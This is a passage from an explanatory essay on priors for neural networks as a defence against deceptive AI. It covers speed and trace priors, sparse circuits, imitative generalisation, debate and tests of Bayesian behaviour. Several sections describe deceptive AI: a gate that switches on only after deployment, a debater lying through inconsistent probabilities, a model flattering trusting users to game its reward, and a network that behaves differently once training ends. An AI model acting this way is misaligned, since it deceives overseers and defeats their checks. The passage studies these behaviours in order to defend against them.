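Deception may also require very little extra computation. A model with memory could work out once that it should behave well and then look up the stored conclusion. The effect of the penalty then depends on how the designer balances speed against simplicity. Suppose deception makes a program 1% slower but 20 bits shorter. The speed prior of Filan and colleagues penalises each doubling of running time by one bit, so the extra 1% adds only 0.014 bits, and the deceptive program has about a million times the weight of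 the honest one. With a penalty of one bit per gate, making a million-gate circuit 1% larger adds 10,000 bits, far more than the 20 bits saved.

Hubinger considers circuit size the best answer to this problem, because the number of gates already combines speed with a kind of description length, so the balance between them doesn't need tuning. But he knows of no reason why that balance should be the right one for preventing deception.

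Speed priors can also generalise badly. In a simulation of spheres bouncing around in a box, for example, the spheres might collide only with their close neighbours during training. A simple program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres mix. The lookup table mentioned earlier is the extreme case. One reply is that more varied training data would include distant collisions, and that even a circuit-size prior would generalise to collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood. A commenter adds that lookup tables aren't always the fastest. Finding one of n entries takes a circuit about log n layers deep, whereas a rule such as "copy the last bit" needs the same depth however many examples there are.

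A network might also search for a method itself, and the fastest search doesn't usually find the fastest method. Suppose a quick search takes 1,000 steps and finds a method that takes another 1,000, while a thorough search takes a million steps and finds a method that takes ten. The speed penalty favours the quick search, which is likely to stop at the first simple method it reaches. A prior chosen for speed would then select for simplicity and carry the risks that designers wanted to avoid. Hubinger replies that simplicity priors have a similar weakness, since the simplest search need not find the simplest method.

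The last major objection comes from double descent. As engineers make a network larger, its test error often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. If smaller networks count as faster, a speed prior picks the smallest one that fits, which is where test error peaks. A commenter objects that these experiments vary the network's width, and that networks of the same depth take about the same time to run because the units in a layer can run in parallel. Hubinger likewise suggests penalising depth, and notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

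This reply gives up circuit size, which was his best answer to the tuning problem. It also weakens the original argument, because a depth penalty doesn't penalise deceptive reasoning that runs in parallel with the task. Hubinger expects some bias towards speed to make models safer, but how much it would reduce performance is uncertain. Nobody in this debate tested a speed penalty on a deceptive network.

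### The one-gate trace prior

In *Training Trace Priors*, the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn proposes instead to penalise circuits for gates whose outputs hardly vary during training. The penalty targets deceptive models, because a deceptive model needs some machinery that determines when to stop cooperating, and that machinery never activates during training. In the simplest case, it is a single gate that outputs 0 on every training example and 1 after deployment.

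The first version uses entropy. Let pᵢ be the share of training examples on which gate i outputs 1. One way to write the penalty is

Σ [1 − H(pᵢ)], with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A gate that outputs 1 half the time adds nothing to the penalty, and a gate that never changes adds one bit. The designer leaves out input wires that are supposed to be constant. The penalty doesn't define a probability distribution over circuits, so Jermyn treats it as an addition to another prior, such as one based on circuit size.

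Entropy is a poor measure of whether training has tested a gate. A gate that outputs 1 on one example in a thousand adds 0.99 bits to the penalty, almost as much as a gate that never outputs 1, even though a million training examples would have tested it a thousand times. If an image classifier is trained on many images of cats and few of dogs, the penalty discourages separate circuitry for dogs, because that circuitry is rarely active, and pushes the network towards tangled calculations that are harder to inspect.

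Jermyn prefers a version that only requires each gate to output 0 at least q times and 1 at least q times in N runs, with q much smaller than N. If a gate outputs 1 on a fraction p of runs, a penalty of pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ approximates this rule when m is about N/q. With a million runs and q = 100, m is 10,000. The penalty is then 0.00005 for a gate that outputs 1 on 1,000 runs, 0.90 for one that does so on ten runs, and 1 for one that never does. The dog circuitry avoids a large penalty as long as enough dogs appear. With a larger q, the designer requires more evidence before trusting a gate.

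For a neural network, Jermyn suggests counting a neuron as on when its summed input is positive. Training strengthens all of the neuron's outgoing weights the first q times it is on and the first q times it is off. Only the most recent N examples should count, because activity from early in training is weak evidence about the finished network. A commenter proposes the reverse, using ordinary weight decay to shrink unused weights to zero. Jermyn likes the idea but doubts that it solves the main problem, which is that a network can satisfy such statistics without having the property the designer wants.

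### Whether the penalty would disrupt learning

Another commenter argues that the penalty would interfere with training from the first step, long before a network could be capable of deception. A network with random weights computes something arbitrary for every photograph, and its neurons are on for varying shares of the data. Learning requires changing those shares freely, but the entropy penalty pushes every neuron towards being on for 50% of the data. With a strong penalty, the network might learn nothing until training happened to find a tangled arrangement that kept the shares balanced. Honest and deceptive networks would both have needed such an arrangement, so the penalty would no longer favour one over the other by the time real learning began.

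The commenter's example is a classifier that is given only dogs and should always output "dog". Jermyn replies that a circuit prior handles this easily, because the best circuit is a constant wire. The commenter answers that gradient descent can't replace a large random network with a wire in one step. Jermyn accepts that turning a prior over circuits into a regulariser for networks is difficult, and that a rule that works well for one can work very badly for the other.

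Jermyn also points out that the version with q is much less disruptive, because it doesn't push neurons towards 50%. But the count either reaches q or doesn't, so it gives gradient descent little slope to follow. The smooth formula above does have a slope, but with m = 10,000 it is almost flat except very close to 0 and 1. The two agree that an evolutionary search could use the count directly, but this would bring back the computing demands that Abudy and colleagues faced.

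Developers already use a milder penalty similar to the entropy penalty in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks called experts. This load-balancing penalty discourages the model from sending everything to the same few experts. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that it improved both training and validation loss, but warns that forcing equal use may stop experts from specialising. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found better performance when the penalty measured balance over a large batch of text instead of many small ones. These results suggest that a usage penalty can be added without ruining training, and that it helps to measure usage over more text. But an expert is much larger than a neuron, and the experiments did not involve deception.

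### Checking several gates together

An obvious extension is to check combinations of gate outputs. Two gates may each output 0 and 1 equally often but never output 1 together, and that untested combination could matter. Since k gates have 2^k possible output combinations, N examples can cover all the combinations for at most about log₂ N gates, or about 20 gates for a million examples.

The number of sets grows so quickly with their size that in practice a designer could check only very small ones. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20. The penalty would also apply to harmless duplication. If two gates compute the same thing, their outputs always match, so two of the four possible combinations never occur.

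An easier option is to summarise the state of the whole circuit in a few numbers and check how much of that smaller space training has covered. But the summary has to be learned from training data, and it may leave out a part of the circuit precisely because that part was never used in training. Jermyn reports finding no extension with good properties, and estimates that the known trace priors provide only a few bits of pressure away from deception. Three bits, for example, would change the odds by a factor of eight.

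### Sparse weights as a working circuit penalty

Penalising the number of connections has worked in practice. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost all weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each nonzero weight is like a wire in a circuit, so the number of nonzero weights roughly measures circuit size.

Penalising this count corresponds to a prior over weights, for example one in which each weight is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise comes from a broad distribution. By the identity above, making a weight nonzero then adds about 10 bits, plus the bits needed to specify its value. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) multiplies each weight by a random gate that is often exactly 0 or 1. The expected number of nonzero gates changes smoothly with the gates' parameters,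 so gradient descent can reduce it. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cites a proof that this objective is a special case of variational inference under this kind of prior.

Gao and colleagues tried this soft penalty and found that it gave slightly higher loss than a hard limit at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. Their hard limit is simpler: after each training step, they keep the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit initially allows all weights, then tightens over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives. The limit is a cap and not a true penalty, since nothing favours using fewer connections than it allows.

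They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on that task low. At equal loss on the training text, the circuits left in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and nine connections. It detects the opening mark, records its type and copies that type to the end of the string. In general, the small circuits were enough to perform their tasks, and removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance.

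A small circuit doesn't necessarily compute the right rule. To choose between one closing bracket and two, a model has to compute how deeply a list is nested. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found estimates this by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, where the signal gets diluted, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Limiting the number of connections made the rule readable but didn't lead training to a rule that works at every length.

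With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model more capable. However, a wider model has more possible places for each connection. Choosing one million connections out of ten million possible ones takes about 4.7 million bits, while choosing them out of a billion takes about 11.4 million. Description length therefore depends on the model's width as well as the number of connections, so a designer who wanted a strict simplicity prior would also have to penalise the bits needed to specify where the connections are.

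The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that graphics processors handle fastest. Gao and colleagues note that an H100 processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. They expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the extra computation as a drawback, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

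OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. In a first test of the second idea, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. This method helps people understand an existing network but doesn't change its prior.

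## Using human judgement as the prior

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed using people's judgements of plausibility as the prior, because he worried that networks generalise in ways people would not endorse. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, calls her simplified version imitative generalisation.

Christiano starts from easy cases. Suppose a forecaster has a set D of past questions with known answers and a set D′ of new questions. If both sets are small, a person can study D and then answer D′ without machine learning. If only D′ is large, people can answer a random sample of it, and a network trained to imitate them can answer the rest. In the hard case, D contains billions of examples, far more than anyone can study.

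His solution is to compress the lessons of D into a text of background claims, Z, that a person can read. Z might contain a few forecasting models, some assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The best Z maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over the examples in D. Prior(Z) is how probable a person finds the background claims before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person would give to label y for input x if they took Z as true. As with the penalty on gates, this is the logarithm of Bayes' rule without its constant term, but people now supply both the prior and the likelihood. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time.

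Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* sets out the procedure in steps:

1. Show people candidate texts and ask how plausible each one is. Train a network to predict their ratings.
2. Show people inputs from D together with a candidate text, and ask how likely each label is if the text is true. Train a second network to predict these answers.
3. Search for the text with the highest total score, using the two networks in place of people. As the search reaches new kinds of text, collect new judgements about them and retrain both networks.
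4. Give the winning text to people and ask them to label a random sample of D′. Train a third network to imitate them, and use it on the rest of D′.

Each network therefore works only on inputs like those it trained on. The first rates texts similar to ones that people have just rated. Without the retraining in step 3, the search would drift towards texts that this network overrates. The second network handles inputs from D, and the third handles inputs from D′ after training on a random sample of D′. Networks are least reliable when they have to generalise from old questions to a different kind of question, and here people do that instead by applying Z.

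A commenter under *Learning the prior* asked what would stop the second network from itself storing facts about the data. Christiano replied that doing so would not help in training, because the network is trained only to predict people's answers, never the true labels. The only way to improve the fit to D is to put the facts into Z, where people can judge them. The scheme also differs from asking a model to explain its predictions, because people use Z to produce the answers the network is trained on, while a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

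### The husky example in numbers

In Barnes's husky example, D shows huskies only on snow, while D′ shows some on grass. The labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds, so they rely on Z. Two candidate texts differ only in their entry for huskies. The wolf text describes a husky as a wolf-like dog, and the snow text as any picture with many white pixels in its lower half.

Suppose people give the wolf text a log prior of −18 nats and the snow text −30. Suppose also that D has 1,000 photographs and that, under either text, people would give each correct label a probability of 0.95. The photographs then add −51 nats to both scores, for totals of −69 and −81. The difference is still 12 nats, so the odds favour the wolf text by e¹², or about 160,000 to 1.

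A labeller who has read the wolf text and sees a husky on grass might give "husky" a probability of 0.95, and the third network learns to do the same. A labeller who has read the snow text instead might give it 0.01.

Data can still outweigh people's judgement. Suppose someone has mislabelled a few poodles on snow as huskies. Each of these labels has a probability of 0.95 under the snow text and 0.01 under the wolf text, which moves the scores 4.6 nats towards the snow text. Three of them are enough to put the snow text ahead. A single husky on grass in D would move the scores equally far towards the wolf text.

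People can't report log probabilities reliably, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two texts is more plausible. In a common model of such choices, people pick each text with a probability proportional to its prior. They would then pick the snow text about once in 160,000 comparisons, so comparing the two texts directly would show only that the gap is large. Comparing neighbours in a chain of intermediate texts could measure it. If each text were 2 nats less plausible than the one before, people would pick the more plausible of two neighbours 88% of the time, and six steps would cover the 12 nats.

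*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the formula seems to select a single most probable text and ignore the alternatives. This is harmless when the odds are 160,000 to 1, but not in the OR and XOR example, where the exact answer gives XOR a probability of 1/9. Christiano intended Z to describe uncertainty as well. The prior term then becomes minus the KL divergence from the distribution in Z to the person's prior. Under the gate-counting prior, the text "f is OR" scores log(8/98) = −2.51 nats. The text "f is OR with probability 8/9 and XOR with probability 1/9" scores −2.39 nats, the log of the evidence, 9/98, and the highest score possible. Someone who reads the second text would give the correct answer of 8/9.

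### When Z is too long to read

A person given a few pages of background would not do as well as someone who had practised on D for years, and a network trained directly on D might do better still. To compete, the person may need a Z as large as a library. Christiano hoped people could use such a large Z through debate or amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Each system quotes the parts of Z that support its case, so the person reads only those parts. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of a model and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with harder questions.

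A very large Z need not be written out in full, because another network could generate any passage on request. Christiano doubted that this would work with ordinary flat text and preferred a tree, in which the network explains each complicated idea through slightly simpler ones until a person can understand them. About a year later he had moved away from this plan and expected that Z would have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces.

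Barnes describes one way to do that, in which Z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and can start from a network already trained on D. This lets people leave some of the work to parts of the network they don't need to understand. Barnes compares it to helping a blind person label photographs. A purely written Z would need instructions for finding edges pixel by pixel, but with an annotated network, the person only has to know that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are active.

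The notes also have to be true. Labelling the snow detector "husky" doesn't change how well the network fits the training photographs, so people rating this Z would have to notice that the detector responds to snow and not to ears or fur. Whether they could do this reliably for a large network depends on progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the scheme could become a version of microscope AI, a proposal in which people study a trained network to learn what it knows and then do the task themselves without running it.

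### The smooth prior problem

Applying a huge Z to one photograph may require only a few passages of Z, but Prior(Z) depends on all of Z. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, examines this problem in *Learning the smooth prior*, a 2022 post that includes replies from Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger.

In Irving's example, "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "A husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf" are almost the same claim. If each has probability 0.9, the probability that both are true is also about 0.9. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. Treating every sentence as independent would mean that a hundred paraphrases of the husky sentence reduced the log prior by 10.5 nats instead of 0.1, nearly cancelling the wolf text's 12-nat advantage.

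Merging the duplicates first would not solve the problem, because there is no clear point at which two sentences stop being duplicates. A language model can usually write a chain of sentences from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence, each closely related to the next. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an earlier experiment that produced such chains, although some intermediate sentences reversed the meaning of the ones before. If Z includes both a sentence and its negation without giving probabilities, Prior(Z) is zero.

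Shah suggested settling the value of Prior(Z) by debate. For example, one system claims that the text Z has probability 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other accepts 10⁻¹³ for the first half but claims 10⁻¹¹ for the second. They then split the second half in the same way, and continue until their disagreement is about a single sentence. For a text of a million sentences, this takes about 20 rounds.

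Irving replied that the last question is still too hard. The person has to judge how probable one sentence is given all the others but can read only a few of them. The method therefore seems to assume that the probability of the whole text follows from the probabilities of small groups of sentences.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the probabilities of single claims and pairs of claims don't always determine the probability that all the claims are true. Consider the claims that a roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each has probability 1/2, each pair is true together with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with probability 1/4. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but the three claims can no longer all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore cite the pair probabilities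 as evidence for the wrong probability of all three.

Shah argued that if the assumption is only approximately true, a sufficiently intelligent system will eventually find an argument that exploits the error. Irving disagreed, comparing the situation to a numerically stable calculation, which rounds its numbers but keeps the error within a known bound however cleverly someone chooses the inputs. If researchers understood how the assumption fails, they might be able to set a similar safety margin. Neither had a method for doing so, and Irving was unsure whether learning the prior would work.

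Probabilities that look reasonable one at a time can also be inconsistent as a set. Suppose a system defends a hundred mutually exclusive explanations in separate debates, and convinces the judge each time that the explanation has a 5% chance of being right. The probabilities add up to 500%, but no single debate would reveal this. Irving calls this strategy lying "via normalization". He thinks learning the prior could add something to ordinary debate, because it would have to sample widely across the possible statements to estimate their total probability. Hubinger suggests letting a debater point out what its opponent would have answered to a different question, so that contradictions between debates count against the opponent.

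### What the imitating network can still get wrong

A commenter under *Learning the prior* asked whether the scheme only moves the problem, since the network that imitates people has its own inductive bias. Christiano answered that networks do well when they can train on as many random samples as they need from the questions they will face, and that their bias matters much more when the questions change. Another commenter observed that two architectures trained on the same human answers would still give slightly different predictions. Christiano accepts that the imitation is imperfect. When someone asked whether an image classifier built this way would still be fooled by tiny, deliberate changes to a photograph, he said it would.

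A good average score can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a network gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10,000. If people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and the network then answers 10,000 more questions, it has a 90% chance of passing every check and a 63% chance of giving at least one catastrophic answer afterwards. Christiano agreed that random samples guarantee only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy, such as adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the network fail. He saw the scheme as a precondition for such training, because developers can't train against bad answers they can't recognise. With Z, they can check any answer by asking a person to work it out.

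The guarantee also requires the network to behave the same way on checked and unchecked questions. A network with its own goals might change its answers if it detects, from the date or some other sign, that training is over. *Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that the scheme does little about this danger, the second of Christiano's original reasons for wanting a better prior.

### Searching over text with language models

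Christiano and Barnes both expected the search for Z to be difficult, because text has no gradient to follow. They suggested having people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate them. Language models can now write and revise hypotheses, which makes parts of the scheme practical. Nobody appears to have published a full implementation in which human ratings of plausibility help choose the text, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 closely resemble individual steps of the scheme.

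Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, use a language model with 70 billion parameters to propose rules in plain English and to apply them to new inputs. They keep ten rules at a time. At each step the model sees a rule's predictions on ten training examples and proposes a revision. The revision replaces the old rule with probability

min(1, likelihood of the examples under the new rule / likelihood under the old rule)

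For classification, each correct prediction is assigned a probability of 0.95 and each mistake 0.05, so a revision that makes one extra mistake has a 1 in 19 chance of being accepted.

The standard formula for sampling from a posterior, Metropolis-Hastings, also multiplies by the ratio of the two rules' prior probabilities and by a correction for how often the model proposes each rule. Zhang and colleagues leave out both factors because they can't calculate them. Leaving them out would be exact if every proposal were a fresh draw from the prior, because the two factors would then cancel. They don't cancel here because each proposal depends on the current rule and that rule's mistakes.

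In the husky example, the wolf text and the snow text fit the training photographs equally well, so the method always accepts a switch from one to the other. The 12 nats do not affect that decision. Plausibility affects the result only through which rules the language model tends to write.

A second version of the method gives more weight to rules that fit the 40 most recent examples, and replaces poor rules with revised copies of good ones. On a task where the label depends on whether the sum of four numbers is even, this version reached 100% accuracy in all three runs. A single chain of revisions without any filter averaged 87%. A majority vote of five such chains averaged 67%, because the chains that had found the right rule were outvoted. The method took about 15 times as long as a single chain. All seven tasks were small and artificial, with 100 training examples and 60 test examples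 each.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses Python programs as hypotheses. A language model is given 100 labelled examples and writes up to five programs, and the method keeps the one with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. This resembles guess-and-check, except that the model bases its guesses on the first 100 examples. If half of its proposals were correct, five independent attempts would all fail about 3% of the time.

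With GPT-5-Thinking and the ability to run code, the method scored 100% on ten of 13 tasks with inputs of length 100. One of the ten was computing the parity of ten unknown bits out of 100, which could be any of about 17 trillion subsets. Language models with one to two billion parameters stayed near 50% on that task, whether Singhal and colleagues trained them from scratch or fine-tuned them, and training with 100,000 examples didn't help. GPT-5-Thinking also scored only 50% on it when it couldn't run code, so its prior over programs was not enough by itself. The method also failed on a task based on a cryptographic function, where every method did about as well as chance.

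Language models can thus find rules that gradient descent misses, but this selection method doesn't address the husky problem. If every husky in both sets of examples stands on snow, a wolf program and a snow program could both make no errors, and the method would keep whichever the model wrote first. The system in *RuleChef* (2026) leaves more room for human judgement. A language model turns labelled examples into executable rules, experts can review and correct them, and the model uses this feedback to revise them. An expert could reject the snow rule, although the system has no numerical prior to weigh against the data.

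### What readable text leaves out

Even a perfect search can't help if the knowledge can't be expressed in words. Barnes notes that people learn dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, and that it is unclear how to write down what a network has learned about protein folding. Diagrams could help with dog breeds, and an annotated network might help with protein folding.

Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, provide some evidence on how much text can convey. They compared two ways of improving a language model's score on a task. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Prompt optimization left the weights alone and had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, keeping the versions that scored best. In two of three test settings, none of the instructions it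 found scored as high as reinforcement learning did. Showing the second model examples of the retrained model's behaviour closed part of the gap, so at least part of the gap arose because the search had missed better instructions, not because language couldn't express them.

The researchers had deliberately built a flaw into each scoring system. In one setting, a model could score well by agreeing with false beliefs when the user was trusting and correcting them when the user was sceptical. The optimised instructions described this strategy explicitly, including how to tell the two kinds of user apart. The strategy rarely appeared in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers had another language model delete the instructions for exploiting the flaws, the cheating decreased and much of the legitimate improvement remained.

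This deletion partly substitutes for Prior(Z), since it removes claims that fit the rewards but that people would not endorse. However, it happens after the search, whereas imitative generalisation would give unacceptable texts low scores throughout the search. The deletion also missed some instructions that looked harmless but still led the model to cheat. Imitative generalisation partly guards against this because the score depends on how people would apply Z. A hidden meaning that only a model responds to can improve the score only if the network imitating people makes a mistake. A commenter on the post pointed out the similarity to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on it.

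A full implementation might use a language model in place of most of the human raters, so it matters how closely a model can match human judgement. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on people's answers in a rule-learning task predicted how other people learned new rules better than the best earlier Bayesian models did. A model fine-tuned on the correct answers learned the rules more accurately but matched people's responses poorly. A model that replaces human raters would therefore need to be trained on human judgements, including mistaken ones. The experiment measured how people apply rules as they learn them, which is closer to P(y | x, Z) than to Prior(Z). Participants did not rate how plausible a long text of background claims was.

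## Testing whether the prior was realised

After training, a designer has to check that the network predicts as a Bayesian with the target prior would. This requires tests that compare the network with the prior. Accuracy on real data can't show that the two match, because a network can predict better by departing from its stated prior, as several networks in earlier sections did.

Most of these tests take far less compute with a prior-data fitted network, which handles each new dataset in a single pass. With the other methods, checking predictions on a hundred datasets usually requires training a hundred networks.

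### Random functions and exact answers

The first test comes before training. The designer draws random functions from the weight prior, or random datasets from the sampler, and counts how often they have properties the designer has an opinion about. If blood pressure should fall with age in 5% of functions, about 50 of 1,000 random networks should show a fall, give or take 7. This test catches a badly matched weight prior or an error in the sampler, but it can't show what training will do.

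After training, the best test is a small problem with a known answer. For the coin with a uniform prior, the exact probability of heads after seven heads in ten tosses is 0.667. If a network answers 0.70, its KL divergence from the exact answer is

0.667 log(0.667/0.70) + 0.333 log(0.333/0.30) ≈ 0.0026 nats

Without the formula, a tester would need about 3,000 simulated datasets with seven heads to detect an error this small from the outcomes of the next toss. A network that had learned the Beta(10, 10) prior perfectly would output 0.567, which is 0.021 nats from the exact answer under the uniform prior. This is eight times the error of the network that learned the uniform prior slightly inaccurately.

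*Universal priors* found the close match between a transformer and exact hierarchical Bayes answers through a comparison of this kind. These answers average over possible distributions of the unknown quantities and are usually hard to compute, so the researchers limited the training prior to two, five or ten candidate distributions. To make the comparison informative, they chose candidates for which even the exact answer had sizeable errors. The transformer's distance from the exact answer was very small relative to those errors.

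On inputs longer than those in training, however, the transformer acted as if each observation counted for only a fraction of one, roughly the training length divided by the new length. Attention averages over examples, so a network without position markers can respond to the proportions among them but not to their total number. If this scaling held exactly, a network trained only on sets of ten tosses would output 0.667 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and also after 700 in 1,000, although the correct answer for 1,000 tosses is 0.700.

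### Choosing the right reference

The tester also has to compute the right exact answer. A common method draws functions from the posterior given the dataset and averages their predictions at the new input. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that this leaves out the information in the new input itself.

Suppose a table comes from one of two hospitals, and the rows so far leave them equally likely. The next patient is 80 years old. Patients of that age are three times as common in the first hospital as in the second. In the first hospital, 90% of them have a certain disease, compared with 10% in the second. The patient's age raises the probability of the first hospital to 75%, so the probability of disease is 0.70. Without this update, averaging over the two hospitals gives 0.50. A tester who used 0.50 as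 the reference would wrongly assign an error of 0.087 nats to a perfect network.

The problem can arise whenever the same random process determines both the inputs and the rule for the labels, as in the causal models behind TabPFN and TabICL. In one example, the wrong reference made a network's error look about 95 times as large as it was. Weighting each posterior draw by the probability it gives to the new input corrects the reference. With enough data the two references usually converge, because the dataset alone then identifies the process.

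### A reference from 24 Markov chains

Most useful priors have no exact formula, so the next best reference is a long Markov chain run. The most thorough comparison of this kind is *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026). Müller and colleagues had earlier tested simpler problems, but their Markov chain reference predicted worse than the network, so it could not show how much the network could still improve.

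Running a Markov chain requires calculating how probable the data are under each candidate rule. The samplers behind current table models make this impractical because they contain hidden variables, change the number of variables from one dataset to the next, and sometimes discard datasets whose labels are too hard to predict. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore kept TabICL's realistic generator for the inputs but used a small random network with two hidden layers to produce the labels. They also ran tests with plain Gaussian inputs. They drew the inputs independently of the small network's weights, so a new input gave no information about the labelling rule.

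They trained versions of TabICLv2 from scratch on 3.2 million such tables and tested them on datasets of 4 to 4,096 examples. For each test task, they ran 24 chains from different starting points, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and kept every tenth sample. The reference stopped improving after about 12 chains.

The networks came very close to the reference at all dataset sizes, though the reference predicted slightly better overall. With 1,024 or more examples, over 80% of the remaining error came from the worst 10% of inputs, which lay near the boundary between the two classes.

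The networks used large datasets less well than small ones. A network's divergence from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain with 64 examples, and 5.5 times with 4,096. When large datasets were rarer in training, these ratios rose to 3 and 11. The chains disagreed most near the class boundary, so the tester can't distinguish the network's error from the reference's at any single input there. In a similar test with numerical labels, the pooled chains became too uncertain on the largest datasets, and the network predicted better than they did.

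### Context, prior and amortisation error

The amortisation error is the KL divergence from the exact predictions to the network's, averaged over datasets drawn from the training prior. Hülskamp and colleagues separate this error from two other reasons a network predicts worse than someone who knows the true rule.

Even an exact Bayesian has context error, because a finite dataset leaves the rule uncertain. After seven heads in ten tosses, a Bayesian with the uniform prior has an expected loss 0.040 nats higher than someone who knows the coin's true probability. The network that answers 0.70 adds only 0.0026 nats of amortisation error.

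The other is prior error, which arises when real tasks don't follow the training prior. If the coins' biases really come from the uniform distribution, a network that predicts perfectly under a Beta(10, 10) prior has a prior error of 0.021 nats after these tosses.

For real tasks in general, let λ be the share that the prior could have produced. The excess loss is then

coverage + λ(amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) · off-support

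The prior error is the sum of coverage, transport and off-support terms. Coverage measures how far the real rules are from the nearest rules that the prior allows. Transport is positive when the network does worse on the kinds of task that are more common in real use than under the prior. The Beta(10, 10) network's 0.021 nats are transport error, since that prior allows every coin but makes strongly biased ones too rare. The off-support term compares the network with the nearest allowed rule on tasks outside the prior. It can be negative, because a network may generalise beyond its prior.

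Training on the sampler targets only one of these terms, the amortisation error. A poor score on real data therefore doesn't show that the network failed to learn its prior. The amortisation error has three sources: too few simulated datasets, an architecture that can't represent the exact answer, and an optimiser that doesn't find the best weights.

### Calibration

The next test is whether the network is calibrated on tasks simulated from the prior. Exact Bayesian predictions are calibrated on average over tasks drawn from their own prior, but may not be on tasks drawn from other distributions.

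Predictions can be well calibrated and still be wrong. Under the uniform prior, a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all simulated tosses are heads. But after seven heads in ten tosses, its prediction is 0.057 nats from the exact answer. Hülskamp and colleagues found that with at least 64 examples, their main test network and the Markov chain reference were both almost perfectly calibrated on average. Yet with 4,096 examples, the network's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains' predictions for over a third of inputs.

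### Feeding back the model's own samples

A Bayesian cannot learn anything, on average, from data it makes up itself. After seven heads in ten tosses, the exact probability of heads is 8/12. A made-up head would raise it to 9/13 and a made-up tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

(8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 8/12

so the average prediction does not move. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for every prior over independent tosses of the same coin, so the tester does not need to know the exact answer. If a network's predictions drift as the tester feeds its own samples back to it, it is not following Bayes' rule under any such prior.

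Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this test on language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. They put 50 simulated coin tosses in the prompt and had the models generate more. Over 25 new tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 new tosses, the models left that range more often. When the prompt contained numbers drawn from a Gaussian instead, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted, even on short runs.

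Long runs are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it would do so in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. These models are also old, and nobody had trained them on a stated prior. Prior-data fitted networks do better. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for their wider use, reports that the spread of their predictions shrinks slightly over the first few steps and then stays stable.

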